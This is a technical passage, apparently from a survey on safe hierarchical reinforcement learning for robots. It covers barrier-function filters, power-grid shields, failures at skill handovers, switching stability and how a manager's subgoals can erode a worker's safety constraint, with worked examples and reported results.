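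After a step of 0.1 seconds at the corrected speed, the robot is 0.45 metres from the edge, and its maximum speed is now 0.45 metres per second. If the worker keeps proposing 0.8 metres per second, the filter keeps reducing it, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. After ten steps, the robot is still 0.17 metres from the water, and it never reaches it. The theory assumes that the filter corrects the speed continuously. Steps of 0.1 seconds are short enough here, but if the filter corrected the speed only every two seconds, a robot half a metre from the edge would drive one metre before the next correction.

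For a heavy robot, the worker sets the acceleration instead of the speed, and distance alone is not enough. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the patch, is moving towards it at 1.2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs $1.2^2/2 = 0.72$ metres to stop, so it will get wet whatever the filter does. The safe set has to exclude this state, for example by using

$$b = x - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}},$$

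the distance left over after the hardest possible braking. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, include a braking distance of this kind in the margin that each of their robots keeps from others.

### Driving skills with barriers built in

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) combines barrier functions with a hierarchy for groups of vehicles. Each vehicle's manager chooses among five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, and changing lane to the left or right. A skill ends when it reaches its target or runs out of time. The managers learn together, but after training each vehicle makes its own decisions from what it can observe.

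At every step, the current skill solves a small optimisation problem to choose the steering and acceleration. The problem has a hard barrier constraint for each nearby vehicle, obstacle and road edge. The skill's own target, such as a higher speed, is a soft constraint that the solver can violate with a penalty. A vehicle that cannot speed up safely therefore stays safe and misses the target.

Training adjusts the settings of this problem, such as how quickly a barrier may fall, and rewards smooth driving close to the target speed and the centre of the lane. The workers therefore learn their skills with the barriers in place, whereas a filter added after training can interfere with behaviour they have already learned. The managers share the constraint, because their reward includes a penalty for violating the barriers.

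The main safety theorem extends the invariance result for barrier functions to the whole hierarchy. It assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and that the skills share one safe set when the manager switches between them.

The safe start is a strong assumption. A new constraint appears whenever another vehicle comes within sensor range, and Ahmad and colleagues assume that each constraint holds when it first appears. If a car pulls out two metres ahead of a fast vehicle, the theorem's guarantee does not apply. In their simulator, new vehicles appear at random entry points, and crashed vehicles stay on the road as obstacles for ten steps.

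The theorem also applies only when the optimisation problem has a solution. There may be none if one barrier requires the vehicle to brake while another requires it to keep ahead of the car behind, since the brakes and steering have limits. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that the vehicle stays within the safe set defined by the barriers. Ahmad and colleagues let training adjust the size of the safety circles around other vehicles, so the guarantee rules out collisions only if those circles remain large enough.

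### What happened on the road

Ahmad and colleagues tested their method on five simulated road layouts with 15 to 40 vehicles. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their destination. It includes two versions of the method with a part removed. In one, the manager picks skills at random, and in the other, the skills come from a standard controller without barriers. The table also includes two flat methods with cost limits in their training objectives, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, from the conference version of the paper.

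| Road layout | Full method | Random manager | Skills without barriers | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99 | 94 | 0 | 34 | 32 |
| Intersection | 97 | 86 | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Roundabout | 99 | 68 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Bottleneck | 99 | 65 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Tollgate | 99 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full method was close to 100 per cent from the start of training, which a worker that has to learn its cost limit from experience could not match. The two flat methods also lacked a manager and ready-made driving skills, so the gap between them and the full method does not isolate the effect of using filters instead of cost limits. CoPo, a flat method without a formal cost limit, did better than both of them on every layout except the tollgate, where all three scored zero. A fairer test of the barriers is to compare the full method with the version that kept the hierarchy but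 had no barriers, which failed almost completely.

Heavier penalties were not an adequate substitute for barriers. On the bottleneck layout, Ahmad and colleagues raised the penalty for unsafe behaviour in the flat methods from 1 to 5 and then 10. CoPo's success rate fell from 75 to 72 and then 66 per cent, while IPPO's rose from 9 to 58 per cent and then dropped to 18.

The random manager is the most relevant case for deciding where to place the constraint. If the barriers held under any request, random requests could delay vehicles but not make them crash. Success fell to 65 per cent on the bottleneck layout, but this figure does not show whether the barriers held, because vehicles that get stuck and run out of time count as failures along with those that crash.

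When Ahmad and colleagues reduced the lane width from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97 to 90 per cent. Some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes, and others hit the edge of the road, which the barriers were supposed to prevent. The collisions may have happened because the barriers use a simpler model of a vehicle than the simulator does, or because sometimes no action in a narrow lane satisfies every barrier.

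Success also depended heavily on the settings. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed them at the extremes of their allowed ranges instead of training them, the success rate fell to 52 per cent on the merging layout and to zero on the other four. When they switched off the road-edge barriers at random half the time, the success rate fell to between 55 and 92 per cent.

### A shield on a power grid

Filters can also use simulation. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, puts a shield beneath a learned manager. At each step the manager proposes either to do nothing or to disconnect a power line. The shield simulates the next step and rejects the proposal if any line would carry too much power. The system has no learned worker, so its hierarchy is simpler than the delivery robot's.

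The paper's main text and appendix describe the shield differently. In the main text, the shield normally allows lines to reach 100 per cent of their thermal limit and replaces a rejected action with the safe action that changes it least. In the appendix, the threshold is 98 per cent and the shield replaces a rejected action with a do-nothing action.

Malik trained the manager on a small grid and then tested it on the same grid with forced line outages. The table shows averages over 20 episodes of up to 200 steps each. A load above 1 means a line exceeded its thermal limit.

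| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load | Actions rejected per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Manager with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield kept the flat policy running about three times as long, but it did not keep the lines within their limits. An outage can overload a line whatever the controller does next, and disconnecting another line may make things worse. The shield replaces a rejected action with inaction, which works for a robot that can stop. In a grid, electricity keeps flowing when the controller does nothing, so inaction can also be unsafe, and the shield then has no safe alternative.

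The manager's results were much better than the shielded flat policy's. Most of the improvement must come from the manager's proposals, because the shield rejected only one action every four episodes and so can account for little of it.

The advantage did not clearly carry over to a larger grid, where Malik ran the controllers without retraining. All four versions lasted the full 200 steps. The highest line load averaged 0.88 for the flat policy, 0.91 for the shield with random or simple proposals, 0.98 for the manager alone, and 0.87 for the manager with a filter. Malik concludes that neither hierarchy nor safety enforcement is enough without the other, but on this grid the flat policy did almost as well as the combination and needed no corrections.

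Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that develop later. A barrier function could in principle rule out the states that lead to them, but someone would first have to work out which grid states are still recoverable.

### Safe but stuck

Despite these failures, a filter can keep the system safe for any subgoal, including one the worker never saw in training, provided that the filter's model is right, the system starts safe and a safe action always exists. A worker with a trained limit may also behave safely for an unfamiliar subgoal, but its training objective doesn't ensure this.

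A filter can stop the worker from reaching its subgoal. Suppose the robot is at the northern edge of the wet patch and the waypoint is on the far side. If the worker proposes to drive south-east, the filter removes the southward part and lets the robot slide east along the edge, perhaps until it gets past the patch. If the worker proposes to drive due south, the nearest safe action is to stand still, and the worker will propose the same movement again at the next step.

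Robots in a group may block one another. Guo and colleagues report that control methods with hard constraints often choose poor paths and reach deadlocks when there are many obstacles. In their design, a learned manager coordinates the robots by giving each one a new subgoal every few steps. A fixed controller then steers each robot towards its subgoal and filters the resulting actions. They also object that HMARL-CBF trains more slowly because it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

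Their filter avoids this by rewriting each constraint as an equation. If $h(s) \le 0$ means that a state is safe, they add a variable $\mu \ge 0$ for the remaining margin, so that

$$h(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The filter then keeps only the part of the proposed movement that preserves this equation. This takes a matrix calculation instead of an optimisation. For the robot driving towards the patch, $\mu$ is the distance $x$, and the permitted movement shrinks as $x$ approaches zero. Extra terms compensate for the system's natural motion and for small numerical errors.

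Guo and colleagues trained their managers with three robots and three obstacles. In tests with up to 21 robots or obstacles, the robots still stayed safe almost all the time and usually completed their tasks. Because the filtered controller does not learn, the managers' costs do not go out of date as they would with a changing worker.

A worker can learn to go around an obstacle by itself if it trains with the filter in place and its reward makes the detour worthwhile. If it is rewarded only for being close to the waypoint, it may not learn this, because going around the patch initially takes it farther away. A penalty for each correction could help the worker or the manager learn to avoid dead ends, but too large a penalty could make the worker avoid narrow dry passages that it could use safely.

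Action filters are better suited to banning steps on wet tile than to enforcing a budget for them. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. Even if the designer does this and has the filter block wet steps once the budget reaches zero, a worker could use a whole budget of 10 on the first leg and leave nothing for a last leg that needs seven.

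## How individually safe skills combine into an unsafe trajectory

Designers usually test a cost limit or an action filter on one skill at a time. Such a test doesn't cover the state in which the previous skill leaves the robot, or what has already happened during a delivery. A delivery can therefore end in a crash even if every skill in the robot's library passes its test and the manager gains nothing by taking risks.

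### Arriving too fast

Skill A drives a robot down a corridor without touching anything and ends at a doorway with the robot moving at 3 metres per second. Skill B starts at the doorway and crosses a room that has a glass partition 2 metres past the doorway. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop. It needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and B passes its test from any starting speed up to 2 metres per second. From 3 metres per second the robot needs 4.5 metres, so it hits the glass at about 2.2 metres per second even if B brakes immediately.

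The designer could write the speed limit into B's starting set. The manager then couldn't pick B at 3 metres per second, but the robot would still be 2 metres from the glass, and no other skill could stop it either. Only A can prevent the crash, by slowing down before the doorway.

In general, let $D_i$ be the set of states from which skill $i$ is safe, and $E_i$ the set of states in which it can end. The handover from A to B is safe if

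$$E_A \subseteq D_B.$$

A's own test can't check this condition, because $D_B$ depends on B.

### Handovers in robot experiments

Handovers between skills often failed in recent experiments with simulated robot arms, although the experiments counted unfinished tasks rather than damage. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied kitchen chores such as opening a drawer and then putting a bowl on a plate. The 13 skills succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average from the starting states used in training. In chains of three, the robot completed the first skill in 88.5 per cent of runs, the first two in 34.3 per cent and all three in 7.6 per cent. If each skill had succeeded independently 79 per cent of the time, the robot would have completed all three in about 49 per cent of runs.

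The 7.6 per cent figure comes from the ten worst chains in the benchmark, where the loss was larger than usual. Across the whole benchmark, success fell by 45 per cent in relative terms over one handover and by 51 per cent over two.

To find the cause, Wagh and colleagues waited until the robot stalled and then moved parts of the simulated scene back to their usual places. The results in the table come from a separate run, in which the unaided robot did slightly better.

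| What they put back | Chains completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| The arm | 13.2% |
| The arm and the drawers | 21.2% |
| The arm and objects that the next skill does not handle | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

When everything was put back in place, the chains succeeded about as often as they would if the skills were independent. Even before that, the object the next skill had to pick up was typically within a centimetre of its usual place. Most problems came from side effects, such as an open drawer, which a test of whether the bowl reached the plate would not record.

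The arm mattered little here partly because the simulator returned it to its home position at every handover. Without that reset, it can matter a great deal. In an example from *MobiAgent* (2026), a robot picks a can off the floor but finishes with its arm raised and turned away from the bin it is carrying. The next skill starts from that pose and can't move the can over the bin's opening. The program that checked each subtask against that subtask's goal had accepted the pick-up.

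The failure may also come more than one skill later. *ManiSkillFormer* (2026) divides pouring into grasping, moving and rotating. If the gripper grasps the cup's edge from the wrong direction, the rotation can't pour, even if the movement goes well. A check that covers only the next skill would miss the bad grasp.

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in household tasks. From clean starting states, the robot succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts at picking something up and all seven attempts at opening a door. When the same skills were chained, it completed on average only 19.5 per cent of the steps in each task's reference plan. The two results use different measures of success and the samples are small, but the gap is too large for these limitations to explain fully.

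Rui and colleagues propose counting a skill as finished only if it has met its own goal and left the robot ready for the next skill. They tested a limited version, in which driving to an object counted as finished only when the object was within arm's reach. This check caught 12 more cases where the robot wasn't ready, prompted 25 more attempts to drive closer and turned a failed attempt to switch on a radio into a success. At most handovers, however, the robot ran out of time before it was ready. The check is also less useful for a moving robot. If the robot reaches the doorway at 3 metres per second, detecting that speed there is too late for it to slow down.

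One remedy is to train each skill from the states in which its predecessor ends. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains the first skill, runs it many times, and saves the simulator's state at each successful ending. It then trains the second skill from starting states drawn at random from those saved, and repeats the procedure for each later skill. This should help with an open drawer but not with the doorway, because B cannot stop in 2 metres from 3 metres per second, however it is trained. *BOSS* (2025) adds that the set of starting states can grow considerably over time.

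*BOSS* also describes the opposite remedy, training the earlier skill to end in states like those where the next one starts, as the doorway requires. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) instead adds a corrective movement between subtasks, such as turning the robot's wrist back to the pose needed for the next reach. This works if there is time and space for it.

### Small risks over many calls

Even with good handovers, small risks accumulate. Suppose each call to a skill is safe with probability 0.99, whatever happened before, and a delivery takes 20 calls. The probability that all of them are safe is

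$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

so almost one delivery in five includes a failure.

The union bound gives a simple way to set a stricter standard. It states that the probability of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{any failure}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{20}.$$

To keep the total probability of failure at or below 0.05 with equal shares, each call may fail with probability at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. The 0.05 bound then holds however the failures depend on one another. If they were independent, the designer could allow 0.00256 per call, so allowing for dependence makes the per-call limit only slightly stricter.

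Dependence between failures can still change the true risk. If each of 20 calls fails 1 per cent of the time, the total risk can never exceed 20 per cent. It is only 1 per cent if every failure is caused by a worn tyre that affects 1 per cent of deliveries. Under a limit on the CVaR, a common cause makes the worst outcomes worse, but here a delivery with ten failures counts the same as a delivery with one.

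A failure rate of 0.0025 is hard to verify, because a designer would need about 1,200 test runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a skill meets it. In the experiments of Rui and colleagues, one placement skill succeeded in all six of its tests. At the same confidence level, that result rules out only failure rates above 39 per cent. The test runs also have to start from the states that occur in real chains, or the result won't apply to those chains.

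The manager determines the number of calls. If it learns to divide the same delivery into 40 shorter legs and each still carries a risk of 0.0025, the bound on the total risk rises to 0.10.

### Allowances that start afresh

Cost allowances that reset with each call also add up, even if the manager orders no unnecessary legs. Suppose a skill may take 2 wet steps per call, and it uses both before running out of time halfway across a wet corridor. The manager calls it again to finish the crossing, which resets the count, so the robot may take 4 wet steps on a leg that was supposed to have at most 2.

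Tracking the remaining budget for the whole delivery solves that problem, but not all problems like it. Suppose water gets into the motor if the robot takes more than 2 wet steps in any 10. Skill A takes 2 wet steps just before it ends, and skill B takes 2 just after it starts. Both skills obey the rule in their own tests, and the delivery's total of 4 may be well within budget, but the robot takes all 4 in a row and water gets into the motor. To prevent this, B needs as input the number of wet steps in the last 10, including those taken under A.

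### Two permitted acts

Some acts are harmful only in combination. Suppose the office building has a chemistry laboratory and a kitchen. The robot may enter either, but after visiting the laboratory it must not enter the kitchen until someone has washed its wheels. One skill delivers to the laboratory and another to the kitchen, and both pass their tests when the robot starts with clean wheels.

An ordinary step cost $c(s,a)$ can't express this rule if the state contains only the robot's position, speed and camera image. The robot enters the kitchen in the same state whether its wheels are clean or contaminated, so the cost has to be the same. If that cost is 0, nothing discourages the robot from entering with contaminated wheels, and if it is high, the robot stays out even when its wheels are clean.

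*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) defines safety for whole trajectories instead. A trajectory is safe only if every segment is safe. The laboratory visit and the kitchen visit are each safe, but the longer segment that contains both is not.

One method trains a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. The network converts each trajectory's label into a safety score for every step. The policy then receives the summary as an extra input and learns to keep the proportion of safe trajectories above a threshold. Without the summary, the policy could not fully comply with the constraint.

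Low and Kumar used a single policy. In a hierarchy, the summary would be useless if it restarted with each skill call, because the kitchen skill would begin with no record of the laboratory. The manager could keep the record and have the robot washed before sending it to the kitchen, which is enough if the robot enters the kitchen only when sent. If the worker might cut through the kitchen on its way to another room, the worker needs the record too. When the designer knows the rule in advance, a small automaton can keep this record without learning.

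### Switching between stable controllers

A controller is stable here if it brings the robot's error back to zero when left running. Switching between two stable controllers can still make the error grow without limit.

Let $y$ be the robot's sideways distance from its intended path and $\theta$ its heading error, in scaled units. A dot means the rate of change per second. Two steering skills produce the following motion:

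$$\text{A:}\quad \dot y = -0.1y + \theta, \qquad \dot\theta = -10y - 0.1\theta$$

$$\text{B:}\quad \dot y = -0.1y + 10\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = -y - 0.1\theta$$

Skill A roughly amounts to driving slowly and steering sharply, and skill B to driving fast and steering gently. With either skill alone, the robot weaves from side to side, and the error shrinks by 18 per cent over each full swing, which takes about two seconds.

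Now suppose the manager alternates between them every half second, starting with A at $y = 1$ and $\theta = 0$. The table gives rounded values at each switch.

| Time | Skill just used | $y$ | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | A | 0 | −3.0 |
| 1.0 s | B | −9.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 s | A | 0 | 27 |
| 2.0 s | B | 82 | 0 |

A turns hard to remove the sideways error, and B then drives fast in the wrong direction before its gentle steering can correct the heading. If the manager starts with B instead, the same alternation reduces $y$ to less than 0.01 in two seconds.

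This is also a handover failure. Suppose the robot has to stay within 1 unit of its path. If skill B starts on the path, it can keep the robot within that limit only when the heading error at handover is at most about a third of a unit, but skill A hands over with an error of 3.

Testing likely sequences of skills can't rule out unsafe combinations in general. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) cites earlier two-dimensional examples in which a system is stable under every constant choice but unstable under some repeating pattern. It also shows that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern and still be unstable under some other sequence.

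### One safe set for every skill

Any sequence of skills that starts in a set $S$ of safe states is safe if, from every state in $S$, every skill leads to a state in $S$ at the next step. $S$ is then an invariant safe set for all the skills.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in $S$, and if it is in $S$ at step $t$, it is also in $S$ at step $t+1$, whichever skill is active, so it never leaves $S$. The argument doesn't depend on when skills begin or end, so the manager can choose them in any order, repeat them or interrupt them. The driving skills of Ahmad and colleagues rely on this property, since they all keep the same barrier constraints.

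If the agent stays in $S$ at each step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the union bound limits its probability of leaving $S$ within $T$ steps to $T\varepsilon$. Keeping this bound at or below 0.05 over 500 steps requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.0001.

In the doorway example, $S$ could contain the states in which the robot's stopping distance is no greater than its distance to the next obstacle. A would then have to slow to 2 metres per second before the doorway, because the glass partition counts as an obstacle even though it is in B's room. If A can't detect the partition from the corridor, it has to slow down enough to be safe in the worst room that might lie ahead. The same proof covers the kitchen rule and the limit on wet steps in any ten, provided the state records the laboratory visit and the recent wet steps.

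Even if each skill has its own invariant safe set, combining the skills can be unsafe. Suppose the robot can be in position 1, 2 or 3, or in the wet patch, and the two skills move it as follows.

| Current position | Next position under A | Next position under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Wet patch |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Wet patch | 2 |

A keeps the robot in positions 1 and 2 forever, and B keeps it in positions 2 and 3 forever, so both skills are safe from position 2. But if the manager runs A for one step from there and then switches to B, A moves the robot to position 1 and B moves it into the water. The sequence would be safe if the manager switched only when the robot was in position 2, which is in both skills' safe sets.

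### Ending where the next skill can begin

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, turned this idea into a general method. Their robot batted a ping-pong ball over a beam with a flat paddle and then brought the ball to rest on the paddle. Neither the robot nor the ball was allowed to touch the beam. No single controller could do the whole task, so the robot used 11, most of which juggled the ball towards different target points.

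Each controller has a region from which it brings the ball to its target. Burridge and colleagues shrink this region to a "safe domain", the largest part that contains no obstacle and that the ball never leaves while the controller is active. This excludes even states from which the ball would hit the beam several bounces later. One controller "prepares" another if the first controller's target lies inside the second's domain. Juggling prepares catching, and catching prepares palming, which holds the ball on the paddle. Juggling doesn't prepare palming, because the ball is still bouncing too high.

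The method builds a list of controllers backwards from the goal.

1. It starts with the controller whose target is the final goal.
2. It adds the controllers that prepare one already on the list, and repeats this until there are none left to add.
3. While the robot is running, it goes down the list and activates the first controller whose domain contains the ball.

The ball never reaches an obstacle, because the active controller keeps it inside a safe domain that contains no obstacles, and a switch occurs only when the ball is already in the next controller's safe domain. The "prepares" relation also guarantees progress, because each controller brings the ball into the domain of another controller closer to the goal.

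A juggling controller can keep the ball in the air until a switch is safe, but a skill that ends with the agent reaching a doorway at 3 metres per second can't delay the switch. For such skills, the "prepares" relation is necessary for safety as well as for progress.

Burridge and colleagues tested the method in three sets of 60 trials. In the first set, they introduced the ball carefully, and the robot completed the task 49 times. In the other 11 trials, the ball left all the safe domains, five times while crossing the beam and six times during the handover from catching to palming. Those six failures are direct evidence that safety can fail at a handover, which the experiments with robot arms did not measure.

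The proof assumes exact domains and exact knowledge of the ball's position, but the robot had only estimates of both. The domains came from simulations and trials, and the cameras could misjudge the ball's position just after it left the paddle, mainly during catches. In the first set alone, errors in the estimated position briefly activated the wrong controller 98 times, although the robot always switched back before hitting the ball.

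For the second set, Burridge and colleagues made the catching domain smaller and added backup controllers with larger domains that they had not proved safe. The robot then succeeded 57 times, and all three failures occurred between catching and palming. In the third set they threw the ball wildly, and the robot succeeded only 23 times, mostly because it couldn't reach the ball in time. This kind of guarantee doesn't apply to a ball that starts outside every domain.

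### Minimum times between switches

The two steering skills become stable together if each runs for long enough. To find out how long, measure the error under A by $V_A = 10y^2 + \theta^2$. Substituting A's equations gives $\dot V_A = -0.2V_A$, so $V_A$ shrinks steadily while A is active. Since $V_A$ always lies between $y^2+\theta^2$ and ten times that amount, a run of $T$ seconds multiplies the overall error $\sqrt{y^2+\theta^2}$ by at most

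$$\sqrt{10}\,e^{-0.1T}.$$

This is less than 1 if $T$ is greater than about 11.5 seconds. The same calculation works for B with $V_B = y^2 + 10\theta^2$. So if every run lasts at least 12 seconds, the error shrinks from one switch to the next in any sequence of the two skills.

Control engineers call such a lower limit a dwell time. Peet's *LMI/SOS Tools for the Study of Hybrid Systems* uses the term for thermostats, among other systems. A dwell time makes the sequence stable but doesn't by itself keep the robot in its lane, because the error can still more than triple during a run before it shrinks.

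Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives a switching condition that depends on the state instead of elapsed time. Each controller has its own measure of error, such as $V_A$, which never rises while that controller is active. The manager may return to a controller only if that controller's measure is lower than when the manager last switched away from it. Branicky proves that under this condition, with finitely many controllers, the error stays as small as desired if it starts small enough.

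In the steering example, $V_A$ is 9.0 when the manager first switches from A to B. Half a second later it is 820, so the condition forbids a return to A. If B runs for another half second, $V_A$ falls to 7.8 and the manager may switch back. B then runs for one second in total, compared with the 12 seconds that the fixed minimum requires.

Both rules make it harder to interrupt a skill for other reasons. Suppose a wet patch comes into view two seconds after B starts. A 12-second minimum would prevent the manager from switching to a skill that avoids it, and Branicky's condition might also forbid the switch. If either rule blocks the switch, the robot is safe only if B can avoid the patch by itself.

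## How the manager's subgoals can defeat a worker's constraint

Skills can combine into an unsafe trajectory even if the manager gains nothing from the risk. But a manager trained only on task reward often does gain, for example when the short way to the lift crosses the wet floor. It learns to prefer subgoals that lead to fast deliveries, and its reward doesn't include the worker's costs. If the worker breaks its constraint for some subgoals and this speeds up the delivery, the manager will learn to choose those subgoals more often, even with no information about the constraint and no aim of getting round it. This can happen in at least four ways, though the case for them rests mostly on reasoning because few experiments have tested them directly.

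### Distant subgoals and fixed penalties

Suppose the worker earns 1 for each metre of progress towards its subgoal and loses 6 each time it crosses the wet patch. If the subgoal is 4 metres away on the far side, crossing is worth $4-6=-2$, so the worker does better by staying where it is. If the subgoal is 10 metres away in the same direction, crossing is worth $10-6=4$, so the worker crosses, even though the patch and the risk of skidding are the same.

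The manager gets no reward for setting the nearer subgoal, because the robot doesn't move, but setting the farther one gets the parcel delivered. It therefore learns to set distant subgoals wherever wet floor is in the way. A dry detour prevents this only if it is quick enough. If the detour would bring the robot just 3 metres closer before the manager's next decision, the worker would get 3 for taking it and 4 for crossing, so it would still cross.

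Moving the subgoal farther away stops helping once it is beyond the distance the robot can travel before the next decision. If the robot can cover at most 10 metres in that time, a penalty above 10 would prevent every crossing, including the occasional one that a budget allows.

Gorbov and colleagues give their worker this kind of objective, with a fixed weight on predicted safety of 6 in their maze and robot-arm tasks and 0.001 in their simpler navigation tasks. A weight that works in one task may therefore not work in another. They did not test whether more distant subgoals make the worker accept more risk.

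### Average limits and costly subgoals

A worker that meets an average limit does so only for a given mixture of subgoals. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (2024) defines the expected cost separately for each goal:

$$V_c(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ g\Big].$$

An average limit requires only that $\sum_g p(g)\,V_c(s,g) \le d$, where $p(g)$ is the share of training subgoals that are $g$. The worker's policy determines only $V_c$, since the manager determines $p$.

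Suppose a worker incurs no safety cost on 90 per cent of its training subgoals and a cost of 20 on the other 10 per cent. Its mean cost is 2, so it meets a limit of 2. Even if the worker's behaviour on each subgoal stays the same, the mean rises to 10 if the manager later chooses the high-cost subgoals half the time, and to 20 if it always chooses them.

The manager will shift this way only if the high-cost subgoals also bring more task reward, as they do when the wet route is shorter. If those subgoals didn't help with the delivery, the manager would stop choosing them and the mean would fall below 2.

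### Subgoals the worker has not practised

If the worker has trained only in corridors and the manager begins to send it into the canteen, the worker's cost critic has to extrapolate. Suppose the true cost of crossing the wet canteen floor is 6, the critic's predictions for different waypoints range from 2 to 10, and the worker gets a reward of 5 for reaching any of them. The worker crosses only when the predicted cost is below 5, and the manager earns its reward only when the worker crosses. The manager therefore learns to choose the waypoints whose cost the worker underestimates.

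*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that learning can exploit errors in this way, although the errors were in a learned simulator and not in a cost critic. The study trained walking policies for a four-legged robot in simulators rebuilt from 10,000 recorded steps. None of those steps was a fall, and only 12.8 per cent of the velocity commands used in training lay near one of the 21 recorded commands. The policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes in the rebuilt simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation. A penalty for uncertainty did not solve the problem by itself, since one policy then stood still and another fell every time.

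Training the worker more on the manager's own subgoals should help, provided the training data are chosen with safety in mind. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) retrains both levels on attempts that succeeded at the task. A wet crossing that delivers the parcel would count as a success, so retraining on it would teach the worker to cross again.

### Safe places without a safe way there

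A subgoal can be in a safe location and still be a poor choice. Gorbov and colleagues observed this with subgoals behind obstacles, which leave the worker with the kind of long detour that subgoals are meant to avoid. They give no figures for how often this happened.

In their maze, each step close to a wall has a cost of 1, the manager acts every 20 steps, and the cost budget is 25. A worker rewarded for straight-line closeness to a point behind a wall might press against the wall for the whole interval. One safe-looking subgoal could then use up 20 of the 25, though this figure is calculated from the set-up rather than measured.

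### Penalties, multipliers and filters

The table shows what these arguments imply for a fixed penalty, a Lagrange multiplier that keeps adapting while the manager learns, and a hard filter on the worker's actions.

| Type of subgoal | Fixed penalty | Adapting multiplier | Hard action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | Fails | Restores the average after a delay | Holds |
| Costly, chosen more often | Fails | Restores the average after a delay | Holds |
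| Unfamiliar | Fails | Can fail until the worker's cost estimates improve | Holds if the filter's own model is right |
| Safe but unreachable | Fails if progress is worth more than the penalty | Restores the average after a delay | Holds, but the robot gets stuck |

The worker can incur a lot of cost during this delay. In the 90/10 example, suppose reaching a costly subgoal is worth 30 to the worker and the multiplier is 1, so going there is worth $30-20=10$ after the penalty. The worker stops going there only when the multiplier passes 1.5. If the manager now chooses only costly subgoals, the mean cost is 18 above the limit. With a step size of 0.001, the multiplier rises by 0.018 per round of training and takes 28 rounds to pass 1.5. Until then, every leg incurs a cost of 20. Afterwards the manager returns to dry subgoals, the mean cost falls below the limit, and the multiplier slowly falls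 until the costly subgoals are worth reaching again.

Zhang and colleagues observe that even when the average cost is back within the limit, a single multiplier tends to leave a policy too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in hazardous ones. No multiplier helps if the worker predicts a cost of zero, because the penalty is then also zero. Once training ends, the multiplier stops changing and the worker behaves as it would under a fixed penalty.

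A hard filter checks each action the same way whatever the subgoal, but it can still fail. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that safety filters on humanoid robots did not always prevent collisions when someone chose intermediate goals to defeat the filters.

### What experiments have measured

Feng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on changing the mixture of subgoals. They trained a worker with a cost limit of 10 and tested it on 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard goals in each of four simulated indoor maps. The table shows the worker's mean cost. The "equal mix" column averages the three columns before it, and the last column shows the same worker's cost on the hard goals when a planner supplied waypoints chosen partly for low cost.

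| Map | Easy | Medium | Hard | Equal mix | Hard, with cost-aware waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC2 Staging 08 | 1.85 | 4.77 | 10.43 | 5.68 | 9.62 |
| SC3 Staging 05 | 1.80 | 4.38 | 8.59 | 4.92 | 6.47 |
| SC3 Staging 11 | 1.20 | 3.40 | 11.59 | 5.40 | 10.93 |
| SC3 Staging 15 | 1.87 | 3.23 | 9.75 | 4.95 | 7.61 |

The worker would be well within its limit on all four maps with an equal mix of goals, but it exceeds the limit on two of them with only hard goals. The excess is about three standard errors on SC3 Staging 11 and about one on SC2 Staging 08, so the second could be chance.

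This shows that a worker's average cost depends heavily on the mixture of goals, but not that a manager would learn to prefer the hard ones. Feng and colleagues also sorted the goals by difficulty partly according to predicted cost, so the hard goals were bound to have higher costs. They argue that a cost limit set for one task does not carry over to a worker with many goals, each of which is in effect a separate task. They therefore treated the limit as an adjustable setting and did not expect the worker to comply with it strictly.

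They also measured the effect of a planner choosing waypoints without regard to cost. On easy problems in a two-dimensional task, waypoints chosen for short distance tripled an unconstrained worker's mean cost, from 0.46 to 1.38. On the indoor maps, cost rose in seven of 12 comparisons and fell in five. The worker had no constraint in these tests, but the two-dimensional result shows that waypoints alone can raise the cost.

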